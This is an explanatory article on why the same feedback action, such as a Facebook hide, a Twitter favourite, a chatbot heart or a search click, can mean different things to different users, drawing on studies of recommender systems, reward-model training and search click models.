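# When the same feedback click means different things to different users

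## What is a feedback action, and how can its meaning differ between users?

A feedback action is a user's recorded response to an item or answer on a website, app or chatbot, such as a click, a like, a save, a hidden post, a thumbs up or down, or a regeneration (a request that a chatbot write its answer again). Companies use these records to choose what to show next and to train the models that write the answers. A like is logged the same way whoever gave it, but people use the same button for different purposes, so a system that treats every press the same way will misjudge some of them.

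Facebook's "hide" button removes a post from the News Feed, the ranked list of posts shown to each user. Most people hid posts only now and then, and a hide usually meant they had not wanted to see the post. In July 2015, Facebook engineers Tas and Wang described a small group who behaved differently in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*. Some of them hid almost every post in their feed, including posts they had already liked or commented on.

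Will Oremus reported in Slate in January 2016 that 5 percent of Facebook users did 85 percent of the hiding, according to a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed*. He wrote that a small subset of that 5 percent were "superhiders", who hid posts to mark them as read, much as one archives a message in Gmail. By those figures, an average member of the 5 percent hid about a hundred times as many posts as an average member of the other 95 percent.

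Facebook responded by giving "hide" less weight for superhiders only, who then began to see more from the friends and pages they were connected to. Tas and Wang warned page owners to expect total hides to rise, because superhiders would see more posts and hide those too. The count of a negative signal therefore rose as the feed improved, at least for superhiders. As Oremus explained in *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, the ranking algorithm otherwise gave one person's likes and hides the same value as anyone else's.

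### Explicit acts, implicit reasons

Researchers usually divide feedback into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is an action a person takes to express a judgement, such as giving a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which somebody else infers a judgement, such as the time a reader spends on a page. In *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (2003), Kelly and Teevan wrote that explicit methods require effort beyond people's normal searching, while implicit methods only observe what they would have done anyway. They also warned that observable behaviour need not reflect the intention behind it.

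Researchers disagree about whether likes, hearts and thumbs are explicit or implicit feedback. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) counts likes as explicit, while *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) puts them among the implicit behaviours. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026), a paper on recommender systems (programs that choose posts, videos or products for each user), treats a thumbs-down as explicit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a heart on a chatbot's answer an implicit signal.

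A like can reasonably be classified as either explicit or implicit feedback. Pressing the button is a deliberate act, but the log doesn't record why the person pressed it, so anyone who uses the record has to infer the reason, as they would with reading time. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media apps and found that people may like a post because they appreciate it or because they want to tell the algorithm what to send next. Several interviewees pressed "Not interested" to break up a repetitive feed. They were objecting to the repetition, and may not have disliked the post itself.

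Using even the plainest negative button as data requires an assumption about what pressing it means. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) built a model on Twitter data that treats a tweet's value to its reader as something that cannot be observed directly. The model needed one action with a known meaning, so they chose "See less often" and assumed that a user who presses it does not value the tweet. This is probably a safe assumption for most people. But Facebook's ranking relied on much the same assumption about "hide", and it was wrong for the superhiders, who also hid posts they valued.

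### From a press to a training label

A log entry does nothing until somebody turns it into a number that a program can learn from. Han and colleagues, who worked at Meta, set out the whole route for the company's chatbot:

1. A user can hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart. The log keeps the conversation, the answer and the heart, if there was one.
2. The engineers label each answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1 percent of answers received one, so in a training set of a million examples they raised the share of hearts to 10 percent.
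3. They train a language model on these examples to estimate how likely a given answer is to receive a heart. This is a reward model: a model trained on feedback to score outputs, whose scores then steer the training of another model.
4. The chatbot writes several candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training moves the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scores well. Separate reward models score helpfulness and safety.

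The labels in step 2 are harmless if taken literally, because a 1 records only that the user sent a heart. Step 4 adds an interpretation by treating an answer with a high chance of a heart as a good answer. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they considered the sentiment unambiguous, but they also observed that people often used hearts to end a conversation warmly. A 0 is even more ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the answer, barely read it, or liked it but never leaves feedback. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and the label, but nothing to identify the user.

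Facebook's feed worked similarly. It predicted how likely a user was to like, click, share or hide each post, then combined the predictions into one relevance score. In *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001), Oard and Kim compared this approach, which predicts behaviour first and interprets it afterwards, with one that first converts behaviour into estimated ratings and then predicts from those. They thought predicting behaviour first might be more flexible, because users with different objectives could draw different inferences from the same observations. Facebook used this flexibility to handle the superhiders, when an engineer changed how the system interpreted their hides without altering the log.

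A feedback action can also affect a model within hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into reward signals and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. A misread action can therefore affect the model that the same user works with later that day.

### Notation

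Some notation from Maghakian and colleagues makes it easier to say where users differ. Let x be the user, a the item or answer, and y the feedback action, which may be no action at all. Let r be the user's latent satisfaction, meaning how well the item served them. The system never observes r. In the simplest useful version, r takes three values: 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent and −1 for dissatisfied.

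The expression P(y | r, x) is the probability that user x responds with action y when the item has left that user with satisfaction r. This is the user's communication style, the personal rule that links satisfaction to buttons. What a log can show is how often a user takes each action on each kind of item, and that depends on two things at once:

$$P(y \mid a, x) = \sum_{r} P(y \mid r, x)\, P(r \mid a, x)$$

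The last factor, P(r | a, x), represents taste, which is how likely this item is to satisfy this person. The factor before it represents style, which is how this person expresses satisfaction or dissatisfaction through feedback. We can estimate only the left-hand side from the log.

A hypothetical example shows how much a user's hiding style matters. Suppose an ordinary user and a superhider each dislike one post in ten. The ordinary user hides one in twenty of the posts they dislike and one in two thousand of the others, so the odds that a hidden post was unwelcome are about eleven to one. The superhider hides 95 percent of posts whether or not they dislike them, so the chance that a hidden post was unwelcome is still one in ten, and the hide provides no information about whether they disliked it.

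The formula assumes that the item affects the action only through satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues state openly that different users may communicate differently, but that they assume a given user expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content. This improves on earlier work in the same line, which assumed that all users communicate alike, but it is still a simplification. Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, gave Oremus a counterexample in *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*. Someone may be glad to have read a tragic post and still not want to click "like" under it, though they would happily like a holiday photograph that satisfied them equally.

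### Four explanations for one difference

Suppose Ann and Ben see the same cooking video, and the log shows that Ann hid it and Ben did not. This could have happened in at least four ways.

Ann may dislike cooking videos while Ben enjoys them. Recommender systems are designed to find such differences in taste. Ann and Ben use the feedback button in the same way, and the system is right to show Ann fewer cooking videos.

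Alternatively, both users may have enjoyed the video, but Ann hides whatever she has finished watching. They then have the same taste but mean different things by hiding a video. If the system responds by removing cooking videos from Ann's feed, it takes away something she likes.

It is also possible that neither of them liked it, and that Ben scrolled past because he never uses the buttons. Some people use feedback buttons much more than others, and in some settings hardly anyone uses them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. Every answer came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developers used them on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

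Readiness and meaning are both part of P(y | r, x), but they cause different problems. If Ben is ten times less likely than Ann to press at every level of satisfaction, his presses are as good evidence of satisfaction as hers, and only his silences need to be interpreted differently. If Ben uses the button for another purpose, his presses themselves mislead. The two may be harder to separate in real users, whose readiness to press may depend on how satisfied they are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that draws on thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that people who give ratings are a self-selected group and may press mainly when an answer was notably helpful or notably bad.

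Finally, Ann's finger may have slipped. Advertisers often pay by the click, so they have studied such accidents closely. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, looked at how long people stayed on an advertiser's page after clicking an ad in one of Yahoo's mobile apps. For one such page, they found a small separate cluster of visits lasting around 1.8 seconds, which they took to be the mistakes. They had no list of true accidents to check this against and considered one impossible to build. Slips are more likely on a phone's small screen, so a phone user's record will tend to contain more of them than that of a desktop user with identical tastes.

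Visit length helps somewhat in identifying accidental ad clicks, but *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) points out that it is available only after the click, when the system has already chosen which ad to show. An accidental like or thumb rating doesn't open another page, so there is no visit to time.

All four stories about Ann and Ben produce the same two records. Differences between groups of users are ambiguous in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study in which older users' click-through rate on a recommender's suggestions was more than three times that of younger users, and they offer it as evidence that people communicate in different ways. That may be the reason, but the click-through rates would look the same if the suggestions suited older people better, or if older people clicked by mistake more often.

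Facebook could recognise its superhiders because they had also liked some of the posts they hid. This evidence works only if their likes meant what likes usually mean. Without some such assumption from outside the log, no amount of recorded actions can separate users' tastes from what they mean by their actions.

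## What do people mean when they like, save or react to a post?

People can often explain why they pressed a button, which a log does not record. In a 2016 paper, Hayes, Carr and Wohn asked 25 people in focus groups and 26 in interviews why they use one-click responses and how they interpret the ones they receive. The buttons included Facebook's Like and Twitter's Favorite, a star that Twitter had replaced with a heart in 2015.

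Hayes and colleagues distinguished faithful uses from ironic ones, a distinction they took from adaptive structuration theory, an account of how people adapt technology to their own ends. A faithful use follows the designers' purpose and an ironic use departs from it, so an ironic like need not be sarcastic. Facebook's superhiders, who used "hide" to mark posts as read, used that button ironically. Hayes and colleagues found both kinds of use, and concluded that a like may reveal as much about the relationship between two people as about the post.

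Suppose Ann likes everything her sister posts, including photographs of homegrown vegetables. A recommender that treats likes as judgments of content will classify Ann as interested in gardening, even if she likes the posts only because they are her sister's. Her sister probably understands the likes better, but recipients also have to guess what a like means. Carr, Wohn and Hayes (2016), in *As social support*, found that people make "idiosyncratic sense of the same cue" from different senders in different situations.

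### What Twitter's star was for

Twitter gave its favourite button, a star, two purposes: telling an author that you liked a tweet, and saving the tweet for later. In 2014, Meier, Elsweiler and Wilson, in *More than Liking and Bookmarking?*, surveyed 606 Twitter users, of whom 395 knew about the button and 290 had used it. They asked people why they favourited tweets in general and, because people often misremember their habits, also had them paste in the last tweet they had favourited and explain why. Levordashka, Utz and Ambros, in *What's in a Like?*, later took the same precaution on Facebook by asking people to look at posts they had recently liked and give a motive for each.

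Meier and colleagues sorted 331 reasons into 25 motives. One reason could fall under several headings, so the counts in this selection overlap.

| Reason for favouriting a tweet | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Liking it | 206 |
| Saving it for later, or as a keepsake | 75 |
| Communicating without words, for instance to agree, to acknowledge a message or to end a conversation | 40 |
| The author was a friend, a relative or a celebrity | 31 |
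| The tweet mentioned or replied to the user | 14 |
| Entering a competition | 13 |
| No specific reason | 6 |
| Accident | 3 |

A recommender could easily misread some of these. One respondent favourited the several answers they had received to a question instead of replying. Another pressed the star for a chance to win baseball tickets, which doesn't mean they wanted more tweets like that one. Some people seemed to favourite almost everything they saw, and Meier and colleagues compared this to marking an email as read.

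Gorrell and Bontcheva (2014), in *Classifying Twitter Favorites*, wanted more data than they could collect by asking people, so they inferred the purpose of each favourite from the tweet. They gathered 15,178 favourites from 382 users. They classed a favourite as a bookmark if the tweet linked to or described a third party, and as conversational if the tweet was part of an exchange with the user. They counted favouriting one's own tweet as self-promotion and favouriting a compliment as thanks. They classed most of the rest as likes. Among the English tweets, 60 percent of favourites were likes, 15 percent bookmarks, 14 percent conversational, 9 percent self-promotion and 2 percent thanks.

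In a trial on 688 tweets, independent readers agreed on the category 92 percent of the time. People can therefore apply the categories consistently, but the categories may not match what users meant. Gorrell and Bontcheva acknowledged that, without asking users, they could not tell whether someone was saving a link or promoting it, or giving thanks for a compliment or showing it off.

They also found that half of the users gave at least 75 percent of their favourites to a single category, and took this as a sign that people have a settled way of using the button. This suggests stable communication styles, but there are other explanations. A user with only one favourite will always score 100 percent. Because the categories depend on the tweet, someone who mostly reads news accounts will look like a bookmarker even if they always use the star to mean "well said". As with Ann and Ben's cooking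 video, it is hard to separate taste from style.

### Why the shares are uncertain

Both Twitter studies put liking at about 60 percent, but Meier and colleagues counted the reasons people gave, while Gorrell and Bontcheva counted presses of the button. Heavy users influence a count of presses far more. When Gorrell and Bontcheva gave every user equal weight, the share of likes fell and the share of bookmarks rose, because people who used the button to like posts pressed it more often than people who used it to bookmark them.

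Some users click far more often than others. The median respondent to Meier's survey had favourited five tweets, while one had favourited 55,660, as many as about 11,000 median respondents combined. A habit that few users have can therefore account for much of a log, as the superhiders' habit did.

Small interview studies are good for discovering that a meaning exists. If one user in twenty has a habit, a random group of 50 has a better than 90 percent chance of including at least one person who does. But 50 people are too few to measure how common the habit is, and participants may not mention it unless somebody asks. For example, the table above doesn't include sarcastic favourites. Meier told the Daily Dot that the researchers had not considered "hate-favoriting" and had relied only on what respondents said, so the fact that nobody mentioned it is weak evidence that it was rare.

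*Facebook users' motivation for clicking the "Like" button*, a survey of 743 university students, linked enjoyment, usefulness, compliance, conformity and affiliation to more favourable attitudes towards clicking Like. This supports the idea that people sometimes like posts because others expect it or do the same, but the survey does not give the proportion of likes that come from each motive.

### Is a like just a nod?

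The philosopher Lucy McDonald, in *Please Like This Paper* (2021), argues that likes have no fixed meaning. If a like meant "I like this", people would sometimes dispute whether it was true, as they do with written posts, but they don't. A like can't be a cheer either, because people also like sad news. For example, an Instagram post announcing the death of the actor Chadwick Boseman had over 19 million likes by March 2021.

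In McDonald's view, the social function of a like stays constant. A like is a phatic gesture, one that maintains contact rather than conveying content, such as a nod or small talk about the weather. It shows the poster that someone has seen the post. It also supports what linguists call the poster's positive face, the wish to be well regarded. Friends may even feel obliged to like each other's posts, and do so without really reading them. *How Affective Is a "like"?* (2016) offers some support for this account because its survey participants perceived one-click responses as supportive even without any implicit meaning attached to them.

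McDonald was partly responding to a Zurich court that had treated liking a defamatory post as endorsing and spreading it. McDonald argues that neither a like nor a nod is necessarily an endorsement. Training a reward model on hearts relies on much the same inference as the court made, that the click signals approval. Meta's users who sent a heart to end a chatbot conversation seem to have kept the polite gesture even though no person was there to receive it.

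The argument is a convincing reason not to treat every like as approval, but it is weaker support for the claim that likes are poor evidence of approval on average. People nod more often at things they agree with, and 206 of the 331 reasons that Meier and colleagues collected mentioned liking the tweet. Hayes and colleagues concluded that one-click responses contribute more than phatic communication. McDonald's account is consistent with this, since a like can still be an endorsement, a flirtation or a peace offering in the right context.

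A save that nobody else can see cannot reassure the poster or improve their standing. McDonald's theory concerns likes, so saves do not refute it, but they show that it cannot cover every one-click response. Someone who pressed Twitter's star to keep a recipe also sent the author a notification, so the author received a bookmark as an acknowledgement.

A private save can show interest without the politeness that may prompt a like, but it often records a plan, and people don't always carry out their plans. In Meier's survey, 77 percent said they never or rarely opened their list of favourites, although that figure appears to include people who had never used the button. A save is reasonable evidence that someone expected a post to be useful, but weaker evidence that it was.

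### What changes when other people can see a like?

People can also learn something about a person from their visible likes. *The social significance of the Facebook Like button* drew on a 2013 classroom survey of 26 Finnish students to examine how people use likes to manage impressions and maintain relationships. On Twitter, Meier's respondents treated the star as a quieter form of approval than a retweet, which rebroadcasts a tweet to one's own followers. One respondent favourited jokes without retweeting them because followers might find them offensive or too geeky. Someone who didn't retweet a joke may therefore have enjoyed it but thought their followers wouldn't.

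In June 2024, X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing the public who had liked a post. The poster could still see the names, and everyone could still see the total. If people had been holding back to protect their reputations, they should have started liking more posts that they would be embarrassed to endorse openly.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, tested this with 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, covering eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. The riskier group consisted of politicians, political influencers, people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists, and sex workers on the subscription site OnlyFans. The comparison group consisted of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how much likes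 changed in the riskier group beyond any change in the comparison group.

The estimated effect was a 1 percent rise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent fall to a 4 percent rise. Chuai and colleagues also compared likes on the risky accounts with reposts, which had stayed public, and again found no detectable increase. A few groups, such as left-leaning political influencers, gained likes relative to the comparison group. Those gains disappeared in the comparison with reposts, so something other than privacy probably caused them.

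Chuai and colleagues asked 203 American users to predict how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to like posts on various topics if their likes were public or private. For six sensitive topics, the average was 3 to 5 points higher when likes were private. It rose from 35 to 40 for abortion and from 42 to 45 for gun control. The averages for art and hunger charities barely changed.

Taken literally, those answers imply roughly 8 to 14 percent more likes on sensitive posts, well above any increase consistent with the data from X. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered topics and the observational study covered accounts. Many users may also have missed the change, since nearly half of the respondents first heard of it from the survey. However, Chuai and colleagues found no increase even four months after the change. People probably overestimated how differently they would behave.

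A like on X may have become a better guide to private taste after likes became private, even though the number of likes hardly changed. The researchers had only the total for each post, not records of individual users, so they could not tell whether some people began to like posts more honestly while others stopped because nobody would notice.

### Did Facebook's extra buttons make meanings more literal?

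Facebook's Reactions added buttons such as Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry. In principle, people could use these instead of a Like in some awkward situations, such as acknowledging a bereavement. McDonald left them out partly because another philosopher, Neri Marsili, considered their meanings more straightforward, with Haha expressing amusement and Angry expressing anger.

*Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes* (2020) reports a survey of 255 people aged 18 to 24. Respondents rated every button except Angry as more literal than not. They rated Likes as more faithful to their intended meaning than Reactions overall, and Like and Love as the most faithful of all. Although the newer buttons had more specific labels, people did not use them more literally than Like. A person can press Haha to mock a serious post, but the published summary does not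 address whether this explains the ratings.

Respondents also described Reactions as more deliberate than Likes. People may therefore click Haha absent-mindedly less often than Like, even if a Haha is harder to interpret. The survey took place after Reactions were introduced, so it cannot show whether people began to use Like more literally once they had other buttons for sad or infuriating posts.

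### Pressing a button to teach the feed

People sometimes press a button to tell the recommender what to show them. But only two of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed in China said they liked posts to steer their feeds. The interviewees usually liked and saved posts out of appreciation or for future reference. To steer their feeds, 21 marked posts as "Not interested", 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 19 started new searches. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, the share of all users who like posts to steer their feeds could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent.

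Ordinary behaviour can be misleading when people are deliberately trying to influence recommendations. One interviewee spent longer on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on those about badminton, an old one, because he wanted to change what he was shown. His viewing time reflected what he wanted to see next as well as what he enjoyed. Another interviewee swiped past posts she disliked without marking them "Not interested", because she thought that if many people used the button, the posts might not reach others who needed them.

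Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe this behaviour mathematically. Let u(a, y) be what a user gains immediately from responding to item a with action y. A naive user simply chooses the action with the highest immediate gain. A strategic user chooses a rule π for responding to items, so as to maximise the expected total over T items:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, y_t)\right]$$

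A user's reaction to a post may depend on how they think it will affect what the algorithm shows them later. Someone may enjoy a cat video but skip it for fear of seeing nothing but cats tomorrow. If they believe the algorithm counts only likes, they can watch the video without clicking like. Two people with identical tastes will therefore leave different records if they have different beliefs about how the algorithm works.

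Cen and colleagues built a music player and studied how 657 participants used it over two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever the participants did. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Random assignment made the groups' tastes similar on average, so the gap came from how people expressed themselves, which logs can't show nearly as clearly.

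Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. To address this, Cen and colleagues told half of them, chosen at random, that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also made about seven more clicks on the player's other controls, which the instructions had not mentioned. Obedience is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the prospect of recommendations may also have made people pay closer attention.

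These counts mostly show that people became more willing to click, and a like could have kept its usual meaning throughout. The evidence that meanings change comes from a survey after the experiment, in which nearly half the participants described acting strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they enjoyed so that the platform would not recommend too many similar ones. The survey question included examples of such behaviour, which may have led more people to recognise it in themselves.

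Expecting recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more among older participants. The older group gave 4.4 more likes and dislikes, compared with 2.7 more among the younger group, though that difference could be due to chance. A system that learned only from likes could therefore miss much of the feedback younger listeners meant to give. Several participants also kept separate accounts for different moods, so two apparent users with different tastes may be one person.

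## What can a search engine infer from a click?

People usually click a search result because they want to open the page, but they click before reading it, having seen only its title and a short extract. They choose from a list that the search engine has already put in order, and the click also depends on how far down the list they looked and what else was on it. Clicks still look easier to interpret than likes, because nobody else sees them and so there is no reason to click out of politeness. Researchers therefore often treated each click as a vote for the page.

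### What searchers look at before they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students searching with Google. The students all had the same ten questions to answer, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and chose their own queries. In the first round, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more.

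Google's first result may simply have been better. To check this, the researchers asked independent judges to rank the results by how promising they looked, and ran a second round in which they secretly changed the order for some students. None of the 16 students with usable recordings suspected anything. Six saw Google's normal ranking, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw it in reverse order.

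The table covers the normal and swapped rankings. It counts searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results and the judges preferred one to the other.

| Result the judges preferred | Ranking | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Normal | 19 | 1 |
| First | Swapped | 15 | 1 |
| Second | Normal | 5 | 2 |
| Second | Swapped | 10 | 7 |

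People's clicks favored the better result in 34 of 36 searches when it came first, but in only 9 of 24 when it came second. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people seem to trust the search engine to put the best result at the top. The effect appeared with both rankings, but its size is uncertain because the counts are small and come from just 11 people.

Students who saw the results in reverse order also clicked on worse results, an effect the researchers called quality bias. This was true even when they counted only clicks in the top five places. Judges had ranked the results by quality, with 1 as the best, and the average rank of a clicked result was 3.27 for these students and 2.67 for the others. A mediocre page can therefore get clicks because the pages around it are poor.

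### Reading clicks as comparisons

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a search engine can infer little from a click about how good a page is in absolute terms, but quite a lot about how it compares with the results the searcher passed over. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably saw both and thought the third more promising. Eye-tracking data support this, since students had looked at the second result 83 percent of the time before clicking on the third.

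The researchers turned this into a rule that a searcher prefers a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. Under this rule, someone who clicks on the first, third and fifth results prefers the third to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. The click on the first result yields no comparison because nothing is above it, so the rule ignores the clicks that trust in the ranking could most easily explain.

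In the first round, these comparisons agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, close to the 89.5 percent rate at which two judges agreed with each other. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy. A different rule, that people's later clicks are on better results than their earlier ones, was right 67 percent of the time in the first round and 29 percent with the reversed list.

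Comparing results within a single search also removes one difference between users. If Ann clicks more readily than Ben, her readiness applies to both results, so it doesn't explain why she preferred one of them. But she will still supply more comparisons than Ben, so her tastes will count for more in the total. The comparison also fails if she clicked for an unusual reason, such as checking whether a rival's website had changed. The 80.8 percent figure is an average over all the students, who could include someone whose clicks were much less reliable.

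Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, also pointed out that every comparison of this kind favours a lower result over a higher one. A program that learns only from these comparisons therefore tends to reverse the existing ranking.

### Correcting for position

To use the other clicks as well, a search engine has to estimate its position bias, the tendency of higher-placed results to attract more clicks whatever their relevance. Researchers do this with click models, probabilistic models of how a searcher looks at results, clicks and stops. The simplest ones rely on the examination hypothesis, which is that people click on a result if and only if they examine it and find it attractive.

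Let E be 1 if the searcher examines result a in position p, and 0 if they don't. The probability of a click is then

$$P(\text{click} \mid a, p) = P(\text{click} \mid a, p, E{=}1)\,P(E{=}1 \mid a, p) + P(\text{click} \mid a, p, E{=}0)\,P(E{=}0 \mid a, p)$$

The second term is zero, because nobody clicks on a result they haven't looked at. Two more assumptions simplify the first term. Once someone has examined a result, only the result itself affects whether they click, and only its position affects whether they examine it. This leaves

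$$P(\text{click} \mid a, p) = \alpha(a)\,\beta(p)$$

where α(a) is the attractiveness of the result and β(p) is the probability that a searcher examines position p.

A search engine might show result A in first place 1,000 times and get 300 clicks, and show result B in fourth place 1,000 times and get 100. If everyone examines the first result but only one person in five examines the fourth, about 200 people saw B. B's attractiveness, the share of people who click after examining it, is then 100/200, or 0.5, while A's is 300/1,000, or 0.3. By this measure B is the better result, even though it got a third as many clicks.

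Finding out that one person in five examines the fourth result is the difficult part. The average click rate in each position is a poor guide, because search engines usually put better results higher up. Fourth-place results might get an eighth as many clicks as first-place results, partly because fewer people see them and partly because they are worse. Using an eighth for β(4) would raise B's estimated attractiveness to 0.8, which is too high.

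Chapelle and Zhang explain that we need to see the same result in different positions to separate how attractive it is from how likely users are to examine it. This happens often because search engines constantly vary their rankings. If a result gets half as many clicks after moving down, the new position must be responsible, because the result itself hasn't changed. Without such moves, many combinations of attractiveness and examination would fit the click log equally well.

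A search engine can separate the effect of a result's attractiveness on clicks from the effect of its position by moving the result up or down the page. It has no equally simple way to separate Ann's taste from what she means by a click.

Trust bias conflicts with the assumption that position stops mattering once someone has looked at a result. The students in Joachims's study looked at the top two results about equally often but still clicked the first more. In practice, β(p) includes trust as well as attention, so it is safer to read it as the overall effect of position than as the share of people who look.

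*Contrasting Neural Click Models and Pointwise IPS Rankers* (Hager, de Rijke and Zoeter, 2023) describes two popular ways to correct for position bias. Inverse-propensity scoring gives more weight to clicks in positions that people rarely examine, so a click on result B would count five times as much as a click on result A. Neural click models use a neural network to estimate quantities such as how attractive a result is and how likely people are to examine it. Researchers are still improving these methods, and Hager defended a thesis on them, *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, in April 2026.

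The same bias affects shops and advertisers. In *Nudging Neural Click Prediction Models to Pay Attention to Position*, Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon explain that it can reinforce itself: a model trained on raw clicks overestimates the items that a website has displayed prominently, so the website keeps displaying them and better items lower down never catch up. *Generalized Position-Based Model*, an Amazon paper on predicting how a new ranking would perform, estimates a separate weight for each position from the data. Those weights adjust for where an item appeared, but not for differences in what people meant by their clicks.

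### When the results above matter

The formula α(a)β(p) ignores the other results on the page. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations for position bias. Two of these, that some users click indiscriminately on the top result and that attention fades down the page, did not fit the data well. The best explanation for the first few positions was a cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a result that looks worthwhile.

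In the cascade model, a searcher reaches the third result only after rejecting the first two. If α_i is the attractiveness of the result in position i, then

$$P(\text{click at } i) = \alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1 - \alpha_j)$$

If three results are equally attractive, each with α = 0.5, users click the first in half of searches, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth. If a useless result replaces the first, users click the second in half of searches, although it hasn't improved or moved.

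Chapelle and Zhang found an extreme case among British searches for "myspace", then a popular social network. Users clicked www.myspace.com 97 percent of the time when it ranked first, but only 11 percent of the time when it ranked second. In second place it usually appeared below uk.myspace.com, so most people had already found what they wanted. When the researchers withheld the first-place data, a model based on position alone predicted a first-place click rate of 21 percent, while their own model, which took the result above into account, predicted 95 percent.

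### Separating attraction from satisfaction

The basic cascade model allows only one click per search, and treats that click as the end of the matter. In reality, people open a page, find it useless and return to the list. Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network, a model of a sequence of partly hidden events, allows for this:

1. The searcher examines the first result.
2. They click with probability α(a), judging by the title and extract.
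3. If they click, the page satisfies them with probability σ(a). If they don't click, they remain unsatisfied.
4. A satisfied searcher stops.
5. An unsatisfied searcher examines the next result with probability γ, and otherwise gives up. The same steps then apply to that result.

The probability that a result satisfies someone who examines it is therefore α(a)σ(a). If a page with an enticing title attracts 60 percent of the people who examine it but satisfies only 30 percent of those who click, it satisfies 18 percent of the people who examine it. A page with a duller title might attract 40 percent and satisfy 80 percent of those who click, or 32 percent of everyone who examines it. The second page is the better result, even though the first gets 50 percent more clicks.

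People don't tell the search engine when they are satisfied, so Chapelle and Zhang infer it from what searchers do next. In a simplified version of their model, γ is 1, which means that everyone continues until they are satisfied. The last click in a search must then be the one that satisfied the searcher. If people clicked on a page 600 times and it was their last click 180 times, its σ is 180/600, or 0.3.

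This inference depends on how people search. Ben may open pages until one answers his question, as the model assumes. Ann, planning a holiday, opens five hotel pages to compare them and prefers the second. In the simplified version, only the fifth hotel gets credit for satisfying her. Chapelle and Zhang recognised that people often collect information from several pages, and suggested that future work allow for this.

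In a ranking test using about 44.5 million search sessions and relevance ratings by professional editors, the model scored 2.4 percent higher than the cascade model and 5.8 percent higher than a model based only on position. The score, a standard one, rewards placing good results near the top. Most of the gain did not depend on estimating satisfaction, since ranking results by attractiveness alone lowered the score by only 0.5 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

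The improvement was still small, but it grew to 1.2 percent and became statistically significant when the researchers included later clicks elsewhere on the page. Someone who opens the last result and then clicks "next" probably didn't find what they needed, but the original model counted them as satisfied.

### How long does a satisfied person stay?

Another clue is dwell time, the time someone spends on a page after clicking. A common rule is to count users as satisfied if they stay at least 30 seconds. Using this rule means assuming that everyone needs about the same time on every page.

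In a 2004 study, *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, Kelly and Belkin gave seven doctoral students laptops that recorded how long each web page stayed on screen. Over 14 weeks, the students met the researchers weekly to sort pages they had visited by task and rate how useful each one had been. Display time had a statistically significant relationship with usefulness for only one of the seven. One student consistently kept pages open longer than the rest, and another consistently moved on sooner. A search engine that counted a page as useful once it had been open for a fixed time would tend to count more pages as useful for the first student than for the second, even if both found the pages equally useful.

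Display time also varied with the task for five of the seven students. One spent longer on news pages than on shopping pages, and another spent longer on news than on job searches. Seven students are too few to show how common these patterns are or to rule out a weak relationship between time and usefulness, but they are enough to show that a rule based on display time can fail badly for particular people.

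Kelly and Belkin also had trouble measuring display time. Their laptop software sometimes failed, so they tried to work out display times from a server's record of page requests. Where they had both measurements, the correlation between them was 0.013, practically zero. The server recorded when a student requested the next page, which was almost no help in determining how long the previous one had been displayed.

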